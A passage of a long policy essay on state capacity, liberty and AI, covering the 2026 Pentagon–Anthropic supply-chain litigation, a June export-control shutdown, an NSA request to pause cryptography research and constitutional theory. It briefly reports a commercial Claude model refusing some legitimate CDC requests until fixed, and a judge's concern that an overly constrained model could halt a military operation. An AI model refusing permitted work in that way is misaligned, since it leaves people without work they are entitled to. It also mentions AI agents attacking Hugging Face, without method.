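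Traditional libertarians have two main worries about Cowen's idea. David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *State Capacity Versus Libertarianism*, thinks that ordinary libertarianism can handle nearly all the problems Cowen mentions and that state capacity is "fraught with danger". The Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* says that skilful government has no political constituency, as Buchanan would have expected.

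Henderson is right that a capable agency is more dangerous in bad hands. COINTELPRO would have done less damage if the FBI had been incompetent. The Mises Institute's point is too strong, because businesses sometimes want competent regulators. Early airlines asked for federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly. Cowen's view depends on being able to add capacity without adding scope, which is easier for an agency that tests AI models than for one that collects phone records, since it can test models without learning anything about citizens.

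### The argument from rivalry

Authoritarian states will keep developing AI while democracies debate limits on state power. Under its policy of "civil-military fusion", China passes commercial advances in AI to its armed forces, and in July 2025 it announced a World AI Cooperation Organization to help set global rules. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. If a dictatorship with much better AI could defeat or coerce free countries, their legal limits on the state wouldn't survive anyway.

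The trouble with this argument is that people use it to support opposite policies. Some use it to justify a stronger state, while Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has used it to warn against overregulation. Egan and colleagues cite Europe as a warning, since its share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to about 5% in 2024. But the EU's AI Act can't explain most of that fall because it only came into force in August 2024, though earlier data rules may have contributed.

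Rivalry with other countries also justifies less state power than those who cite it sometimes suggest. It gives a government reason to protect AI companies from spies, buy good AI for its army and repair its power grid, but little reason to read its own citizens' messages. Governments in a rivalry tend to do that too, as the FBI did during the Cold War. Forethought also warns that other countries may see American adoption of AI as a threat and speed up their own, with both sides taking less care. Wartime Britain's record suggests that a free country can compete without copying its enemy's methods.

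### How far each power reaches

How much this threatens liberty depends on which powers the state gets, and the main proposals differ a lot in how far they reach into private life.

| Power | Who has to comply | What officials gain | Effect on an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Nobody | The skill to understand what companies tell them | None, apart from a small cost in tax |
| Reporting by large developers | A few companies | Safety plans, test results and accounts of accidents | None, if the reports leave out users' conversations |
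| Testing before release | A few companies | Early access to models, and perhaps a way to delay them | Sometimes a longer wait for a new model |
| Chip tracking | Makers, sellers and owners of data-centre chips | Knowledge of who could train a powerful model | Little, as long as home computers are exempt |
| Orders to halt | Any company the order names | Control over which models people can use | Losing a tool they rely on, perhaps overnight |
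| Monitoring of users | Everyone who uses AI | What people ask in private | Officials may see questions they would only ask a doctor |

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary" if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt order issued under emergency powers against a model that hasn't hurt anyone meets all three criteria, while hiring expert staff meets none.

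California already requires some reporting from AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. At the federal level, President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Critics objected that he was stretching a wartime power to regulate a peacetime industry, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The order required a modest amount of information, but a president who can use the act to demand safety reports can also use it to demand other things.

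Testing can also widen to cover a model's politics. China's 2023 draft rules for models like ChatGPT required a security review and banned content that "subverts state power". American officials want tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, but the Trump administration has also had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party ideology. That may be reasonable for foreign models that American agencies might buy. However, CAISI already has the staff and methods to test a model's politics, so a law on testing would need to say that domestic models can't fail because of the political views they express.

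Chip tracking stays narrow mainly because powerful chips are expensive and concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and companies own almost all of it. But chips improve, so a fixed threshold that covers only giant data centres today could cover an office computer in fifteen years. Legislators would have to keep raising the threshold to keep tracking narrow.

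Halt orders might be less useful than they sound. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and it was winding down by the next day, when many of their runs ended. No agency could have learned of the attack, understood it and drafted an order in time. Halt orders make more sense for blocking a model's release after a bad test, when a judge has time to hear the company's side. They also need tighter limits than testing does, because a government could use them to shut down a model that criticises it.

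**Monitoring of users** extends AI governance into surveillance of individuals. AI companies already look for criminals among their customers, and have caught state-backed hackers this way. A government could require them to report suspicious users, as the United States has required of banks since the 1970s. American banks now file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, most without the customer ever finding out. Reports on what people ask an AI model would reveal much more about them than reports on their bank transfers, and would probably include just as many false alarms.

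### Models on people's own machines

State powers are fairly easy to keep narrow when they apply to a few large companies. Officials know who the companies are, and the companies keep records and can afford lawyers. Inspectors can also visit a company like OpenAI without entering anyone's home.

Open-weight models are much harder to govern. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy one, change it and run it offline, and nobody can recall the copies. A government that wanted to stop people from running a dangerous model would have to find out what was on their computers. It could search homes, require computer makers to install monitoring software or watch what people download. Bostrom's freedom tag would deal with the problem because it could capture everything on a screen, but it shows how intrusive enforcement would have to be.

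The government could act earlier and stop a developer from publishing a model that failed a safety test. This would still involve only a few companies, but it wouldn't stop those outside the government's reach, such as China's DeepSeek, from publishing open-weight models that Americans can download. The restriction would also affect researchers and small businesses that rely on open models because they can't afford the alternatives or don't trust the companies that sell them. Open models are one of the few ways to use AI without being under the control of a company or a state, so people who fear concentrated power have particular reason to protect them.

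Egan and colleagues describe a way to use the narrow power without the broad one. Once the best models can do something, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models can usually do it soon afterwards. Testing a few companies' newest models therefore gives early warning of what everybody will soon have. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, the government can start getting hospitals to fix the equipment before that ability spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest here, because once a model is on a million laptops, the only alternative to resilience is to inspect the laptops.

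If an open-weight model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, a few months of repairs might not be enough. The government could still control the materials by screening DNA orders and tracking laboratory equipment, but these controls would have to be very effective. A supporter of limited government can reasonably accept strict rules on people who buy dangerous DNA if the government leaves people's computers alone in return.

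### Capture and secrecy

Even a narrow regulator can end up serving the companies it regulates. The companies know more than its officials do and may later hire them. Large firms may also welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

American aviation shows which regulatory powers companies gain most from capturing. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge, which kept competitors out and fares high, until a 1978 law abolished it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept regulating safety, and flying became cheaper and safer. So a power to decide who may build AI is riskier than a power to inspect what they build. But safety regulators can fail too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators struggle to supervise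 a company unless they have engineers who understand its product as well as the company does.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that rules often stop law-abiding people rather than dangerous ones. If governments ban a cheaper way to enrich uranium, firms that want it for power stations will obey, but North Korea won't. An AI licence could likewise slow an honest start-up more than a criminal with a stolen model.

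Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. Some tests have to be secret, because publishing how a model helped design a virus would help others do the same. Government testers also use classified knowledge of weapons, which is one reason to have them do the testing. But an agency that finds a new way to break into phones may prefer to give it to spies instead of warning the public. Secret results also leave voters unable to judge how dangerous AI is, and the case for a stronger state starts from that danger.

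In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how hydrogen bombs work, over the government's objections. Its writer, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Most people would still not want a magazine to publish AI's equivalent of a bomb design. But an agency that tests AI models could say which ones it had tested, whether it had found a serious danger and what it had told the company to do, without explaining how to repeat the test. If it won't publish this, outsiders can't tell whether its secrecy protects the public, the company or the agency itself.

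## How the United States used its power over AI companies in 2026

The power to stop people from using an AI model is among the strongest that anyone proposes to give the state over AI companies. In 2026 the Trump administration came close to using it twice, both times against Anthropic, under laws Congress wrote to deal with foreign spies and exports. In December, an intelligence agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research.

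### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes their later dispute with the company, and the two sides agree on most of the facts. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

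In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". His point about the law was reasonable, because American agencies can already buy a lot of data that they would need a warrant to demand. "All lawful uses" might therefore include much of what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance.

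On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, because a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

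Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Hegseth made the formal finding of a supply-chain risk on 3 March, four days after announcing the ban. The notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

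### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington |
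| **Early ruling** | 26 March: blocked the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: Anthropic won on nearly every claim | 25 September: the Pentagon won, two votes to one |

In its April decision, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic feared the harm would reach billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted it.

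In August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without hearing its side. Her best evidence was the government's whole justification, a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the Pentagon had recorded any worry about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the argument became public. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

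Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. By August the government had backed away from this claim. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

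The D.C. Circuit's majority made a better version of this argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones for ever. He accepted that the company meant well, but held that the 2018 act is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". His argument doesn't depend on a secret off switch, and tests might well miss a subtle tendency in a new model. But the same argument would apply just as well to any other company that trains its own models.

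The two judges in the majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which is narrower, but they disagreed with her about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. They thought it was for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought it was for criticising the government.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract term, and Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. But if the refusal had been the only problem, the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. The attacks on the company's "arrogance" and "ideology", and the ban on ordinary business with it, look more like a warning to others.

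Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson of the D.C. Circuit dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Congress probably meant something deceptive. Anthropic had been open about its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that backed Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but its members are well placed to know how suppliers will react.

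Neither ruling is final. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court hadn't decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In San Francisco, the government appealed against the March injunction, but both sides asked to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal against the August judgment.

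### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's position in this dispute deserves more sympathy than its memo. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended it well the day after Lin's judgment, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". People accountable to voters should set the terms of war. Thayer agrees with Lin that the words "national security" shouldn't end a court's review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for commanders.

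Some of that uncertainty was real. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them for permission if it ever needed an exception to one of the two restrictions, which an officer with four minutes to respond to an attack can't do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and make a military operation fail. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer raised the possibility of "new red lines" at the hearing in May. Anthropic could ask for a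 third restriction in the next contract.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and nobody disputes that it may. Lin said so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The same reasons do much less to justify telling the army's boot supplier what software to use. Katsas answered that the Secretary could make a "clean break" rather than look into every contractor's use of Claude. That is reasonable for contractors' work on military systems, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's wider ban.

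The government's later behaviour also makes it hard to believe that officials thought Anthropic was a saboteur. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had started using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and governments don't usually adopt new products from a supplier they expect to sabotage them. Keeping Claude for another six months is weaker evidence, since replacing software takes time and the delay might just have been practical.

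Thayer's institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters included the Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation also supported Anthropic, although Ball wants the state to deal with catastrophic risks from AI and the foundation published Samuel Hammond's warnings about weak governments. People who disagree about how strong the state should be could still agree that the government had used its power badly in this case.

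The dispute mostly supports clearer limits on state power. Congress could amend the 2018 act to say that openly refusing a contract term doesn't make a company a supply-chain risk. The dispute also supports some extra state capacity. The Pentagon could rely less on trust if it had more engineers to test how each new model behaves when its orders conflict with its training. With several good suppliers, it would also depend less on any one company's terms.

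### The June shutdown

On 12 June the government issued an export-control order covering two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both went offline worldwide. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, and governments have used them for decades to keep weapons and sensitive technology from their enemies. Here the effect was much wider, because Americans lost access to the models too.

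The best argument for the order is that a security flaw may need fast action. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, criminals can exploit it for as long as the model stays online. If the government had to finish a hearing before acting, it would often be too late. A company that earns money from the model also has reason to hope the problem is small, and officials sometimes know things about foreign hackers that they can't tell the company or a court.

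But the government had published no standard for when a model becomes dangerous enough to stop, so other companies couldn't tell whether their own models were at risk, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials would treat a firm they liked the same way. That matters more when the company receiving the order is already suing the government. The order might have been entirely about security, but outsiders had no existing rule to check it against.

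Courts are also a weaker check on export controls than they were in the Pentagon dispute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law that lets companies challenge federal agencies, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. An official who uses short orders may also never have to defend one in court, because an order can end before a judge rules on it. Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a court, and the June order lasted only 18 days.

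The June order came only weeks after Ball had urged people to define the security agencies' role narrowly in advance, and the law it was issued under hadn't done so. The order is a good argument for both limiting the government's power and building its capacity. The government needs people who can confirm a flaw in hours and recognise when the company has fixed it. It also needs a published test for when it can use the power, and a deadline after which an order requires a judge's approval.

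### The NSA's request

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank payments secret. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in their research, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

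OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

The request is easy to defend. If a method for breaking a widely used code got out before anyone had replaced the code, criminals could read private messages or forge payments. Replacing the code everywhere would take years. The request was also much milder than an order, because the companies were free to say no.

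It is less clear how free the companies were to refuse, because Anthropic was still in court over what happened the last time it refused a government demand. Another drawback of a request is that officials don't have to give reasons for it, which usually leaves nothing for a judge to review. A law did require the administration to give reasons for the supply-chain designation, so Lin could examine how thin they were.

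The NSA also breaks other people's codes, so it may prefer to leave a weakness unfixed so its spies can use it. Cryptographers have distrusted the agency for this reason for decades. In 1981 a panel of American academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing them. One member, George Davida, dissented because he thought this would harm free research.

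In 2017 the White House published the rules that agencies follow when they decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Several departments take part in the decision, including some that would rather see the flaw fixed. This is a partial model for better handling of the weaknesses that AI finds in cryptography. A similar process would let officials keep dangerous details secret without leaving the decision to the agency with the most to gain from secrecy. Departments outside the NSA would need more cryptographers to understand a weakness well enough to argue for fixing it.

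### Whether a contract can stand in for a law

In each of these cases, a private company stood between the government and something it wanted or might have wanted. This can protect people, as when Google made the police narrow their search in Okello Chatrie's case. If software takes over the jobs of officials like those who defied Kapp, the company that trains it may be one of the few parties left that can refuse an order.

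But companies are an unreliable check on state power. American telegraph companies gave the government their customers' messages for thirty years. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, but it had already agreed to drop most of the others, and a later chief executive could drop those two.

A contract also restrains the government less than a law does, even when the company is sincere about the terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or block a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. The people protected by the restriction on surveillance weren't parties to the contract, so they probably couldn't have sued if the Pentagon broke it. And the terms applied to only one supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in that deal as "safety theater",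 though as a rival of OpenAI he wasn't impartial.

Thayer's objection about accountability is harder to answer. Many people like Anthropic's two restrictions, but the same freedom would let a company whose owner hated taxes forbid the tax office to use its model for audits. Amodei is not an elected official, and people who approve when a company blocks a policy they dislike should expect companies to block some policies they support.

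But nobody elected Hegseth either, and if voters' representatives should decide how far the military may go, Congress is the obvious body to do it. It could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The ban would bind every supplier and every future Secretary, and people could debate it publicly before it passed. It would also settle this part of the dispute with Anthropic, because "all lawful uses" would no longer include the use the company objected to. Congress might instead decide to allow such surveillance, in which case Anthropic could refuse to sell and the Pentagon could buy from another company.

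Contract terms like Anthropic's are worth having until Congress acts, but they work only if companies can insist on them without risking their other business. For now, the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI to watch Americans depend partly on which company it buys from.

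## Whether constitutions can bind a strong state

A ban on using AI for mass surveillance would protect nobody if officials could ignore it, and a strong government is better able to ignore it than a weak one. Political thinkers disagree about how far written limits can restrain such a government. Some think the problem is smaller than it looks because well-chosen limits make a government stronger.

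### Limits that add to power

The political theorist Stephen Holmes, the best-known modern defender of this view, argues in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that a constitution that stops officials from acting arbitrarily can help the state concentrate on particular problems and win people's cooperation. He finds the idea even in Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French champion of absolute monarchy, who advised kings to limit their own power. A king who leaves punishment to the judges, for example, avoids the blame for it.

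The standard evidence comes from England. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how the Stuart kings forced rich subjects to lend them money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and forced the lenders to renew. They didn't get their money back until 1628. The courts were little help, because a king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

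The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III and limited the king's power. The king now needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan, Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest, and kings lost the power to dismiss inconvenient judges. Lenders quickly became more willing to lend to the government.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
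| 1688 | £1 million | 6–30%, for small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3%, long-term |
| 1720–21 | £54 million | 5%, long-term |
| 1739–40 | £47.4 million | 3%, long-term |

By 1697 England's government debt was about 40% of national income, up from 2 or 3% nine years earlier, and the borrowing had paid for a war against France. William III could borrow much more than earlier kings because he was less free to break his promises to lenders.

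The economic historian Gregory Clark found that returns on private loans and land hardly changed with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which suggests that English property was already fairly secure. His finding weakens the claim that the revolution made England rich, but it does less to weaken the claim that the revolution made the government a better borrower.

A government that wants to make AI safer needs information from AI companies, which may withhold it if they fear liability. A legal limit on how officials may use test results would reduce their power over the companies, but officials would probably learn more. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has the opposite effect because it gives other suppliers a reason to say less about their concerns.

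Limits can also weaken a government. Mechanick (2026), in *The paradox of power*, thinks a state loses capacity when it limits itself too much or too little. One of his examples is the American programme of grants for chip factories. Some applicants wanted courts to hold the government to the "reasonableness" standard that is usual in business contracts. The programme's lawyers concluded that they had no authority to promise this, because the general law on federal agencies set a looser standard. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) argues that a constitution can also make such promises harder by giving the government powers that it can't sign away. For example, Congress could promise never to seize an AI company's models, but the next Congress could repeal the promise.

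The limits England placed on its government in 1688 also worked partly because that government had few officials with which to break them. North and Weingast ask why Parliament, once it had beaten the king, didn't start abusing people's property itself. One reason is that it needed the Crown and the courts to go along. Another is that the central administration through which kings had enforced their demands was gone by 1641, and many people would have opposed building even a small new one because it could grow. AI could cheaply supply most of the administrative capacity that England lacked, and extending software to a new purpose is much easier than hiring and training thousands of officials.

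### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson generalise the idea that power and limits grow together in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They think liberty survives where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn this into a formal model, which works roughly as follows:

1. The elite who run the state build up its capacity, which they can use to provide public services or to dominate everyone else.
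2. Citizens build up their own capacity to organise, through things like parties, unions and protest.
3. For both sides, capacity is expensive to build at first and becomes cheaper past a certain threshold.
4. If one side is far ahead, it has little reason to build much more. If they are evenly matched, both keep building to avoid losing.

The model has three long-run outcomes, which Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate with Prussia, where the state dominated, Montenegro, where clans kept the state weak, and Switzerland, where the two were in balance. The balanced state ends up with the most capacity, which fits Mann's remark that Britain mobilised more fully than Nazi Germany.

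One implication especially relevant to AI is that a shock that strengthens the state can have opposite effects in different countries. Software that makes taxes easy to collect might help a country with a very weak state reach the balanced path, but push a balanced country into despotism. If two countries' citizens are equally well organised, the model predicts that the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic. On this view, rich democracies can't assume that well-functioning states will keep them safe.

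Bullock and colleagues think AI could push countries out of the corridor on either side through three channels. The first is officials' decisions about individual people. The IRS audits many poor working families who claim the earned income tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Better software could handle the complicated returns of the rich, so AI might make audits fairer. But officials also bring loyalties and a sense of responsibility to their work, and nobody knows whether AI can reliably do the same.

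AI could also change how government agencies are organised. Bullock and colleagues expect it to speed up a move towards "system-level" bureaucracies, in which hardly any officials deal with the public and a central computer system makes most of the decisions. In the extreme case, one AI system could run a whole agency by copying itself as needed. A few people would then control decisions that thousands of officials used to make.

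The third channel is the way citizens tell the government what they want. Each person could have a "digital twin", an AI model of their views that answers consultations or even votes on their behalf. Governments would hear from people who never have time to take part. But some twins might be tampered with or represent invented people, and a ruler could point to the results as proof of public support.

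Some of the same AI abilities could weaken the state. A government can regulate only what it can see, and people could use AI to invent identities or hide money in structures too complex for inspectors to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than officials could track.

Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-protecting technology, human officials working alongside AI, and trying out new institutions before they are needed. These are sensible ideas, but a government on its way to despotism would have little reason to adopt them. North and Weingast think a constitution lasts only if it is "self-enforcing", meaning that each main party is better off keeping the bargain than breaking it. Bullock and colleagues accept that the institutions of free societies don't necessarily enforce themselves.

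### Can anyone tell where the corridor is?

The corridor may be too loosely defined to predict anything. Songhori (2026) points out in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that the 2019 book doesn't plot any country's path through the corridor. Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that the book doesn't properly define society, which is half of the theory.

Studies that supply their own definitions of the narrow corridor have mostly found little support for the theory. *The Expansive Corridor* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2023) used historical data to test whether a balance between state and society led both to improve, and found very little evidence that it did. *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor* (Hanioğlu and Yücel, 2023) followed 48 countries from 1855 to 2015 and found that nearly all of them improved, whether or not they were inside the corridor.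 Countries where the state was dominant had about a 16% chance per decade of moving to the strong part of the corridor, compared with about 10% for countries where state and society were balanced but both weak. This fits the older view that a country should build a strong state first and restrain it afterwards.

These tests aren't decisive, because the researchers had to choose where to draw the corridor's edges and how to measure a society's strength. Songhori asked AI models to score twelve countries' state and social power decade by decade. The models placed most countries where the book's theory implies, but they put Zambia, whose state Songhori had expected to be strong only on paper, inside the corridor. Their scores for changes in state power barely correlated with an expert index, perhaps because the index measures control of territory, which hardly changes in a settled country.

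The 2022 model makes predictions that could turn out false, but testing them requires a measure of state and social power that researchers agree on. Until there is one, a legislator can't use the corridor to judge whether a particular system for auditing taxes would push the country out of it.

Such vagueness can also favour the state. McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, complains that Acemoglu and Robinson are enthusiastic about an ever bigger state as long as it is somehow "caged". An official could defend almost any new AI power by predicting that society will grow strong enough to check it, and the government would have the power immediately, even if the check never developed.

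### Parchment barriers

In *Federalist* 48, written in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison doubted that "parchment barriers" could keep each branch of government within its bounds. Pennsylvania's constitution set such limits, but an official review had found that the state's legislature kept breaking them. It passed laws without first printing them for the public to consider, which the constitution required, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

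In *Federalist* 51, Madison proposed giving the people in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to be important will object when a president ignores the Senate. Madison wanted a government strong enough to control the governed but also obliged to control itself.

His mechanism works less well when the rivals belong to the same party. A senator whose career depends on the president's supporters may gain more by defending the president than by defending the Senate. Elections can restore the rivalry, as they will in January 2027 when Democrats take over Congress, but by then a president may have had years to build a new system.

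Some libertarians doubt that any constitution can bind a strong state. The economist Anthony de Jasay, in Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), finds it irritating that classical liberals write as if drafting a constitution were a plausible way to get limited government. He once compared a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer has the key. The people it is meant to bind can amend it, interpret it and choose its judges.

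The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a similar conclusion about American presidents, with much less regret. Their argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) goes roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, only the president has the information and speed to act.
2. So Congress hands over broad powers, and judges are reluctant to interfere.
3. Laws that Congress passes afterwards to restrain presidents mostly fail.
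4. Presidents are still restrained by politics, because they need public support and have to persuade people that they can be trusted.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is good evidence for the third premise. It requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency that a president has declared. Congress did not vote on ending one until 2019, when both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years.

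Robert Black, interviewed in The UnPopulist's *A Government Limited by the People Was Hard Won But Easily Lost*, thinks a "Schmittian order" is now replacing Madison's. Carl Schmitt was a Nazi legal theorist who thought the real ruler is whoever decides when there is an emergency. Posner and Vermeule borrow from Schmitt, but they expect elections and public opinion to prevent a dictatorship.

Courts have sometimes stopped a president in a crisis. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them the same day. Posner and Vermeule could reply that Truman was very unpopular, so defying the Court would have damaged him politically. Law and politics are hard to separate in such cases, because a ruling gives a president's opponents something clear to rally around.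 The two rulings on Anthropic fit both views, since one court stopped the government from punishing a critic and another was unwilling to second-guess the military.

If Posner and Vermeule are right that politics restrains presidents more than law does, AI looks more dangerous. Voters can't object to a surveillance system they have never heard of, and a president who can have software carry out orders needs other people's trust less. If AI weakens these political restraints, the country will have to rely much more on laws that have done little to restrain presidents.

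### Rights with someone to defend them

Some written rights fail more often than others. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compares constitutions around the world with how governments behaved. It distinguishes rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming a union, a political party or a religious community, from those they exercise on their own, such as free speech or freedom from torture. Protection of an organisational right tended to improve after a country added it to its constitution, but protection of an individual right generally didn't.

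Chilton and Versteeg argue that a union has members, money, lawyers and an obvious interest in defending the right to have unions, while someone whom the police have beaten in a cell has none of these. They claim only that organisations can slow a determined government down and make repression harder, not that they can stop it. The evidence is also partly correlational. Countries that already have strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, though comparing each country before and after it adopts those rights partly addresses this problem.

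Privacy looks like a right that constitutions protect poorly. When the state reads people's messages, each person suffers a small, separate harm, usually without knowing it. The people pursued under Robodebt were similarly isolated from one another. A constitutional right not to have AI read one's messages might therefore achieve little unless civil liberties groups could sue on everyone's behalf. American courts make that difficult. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages.

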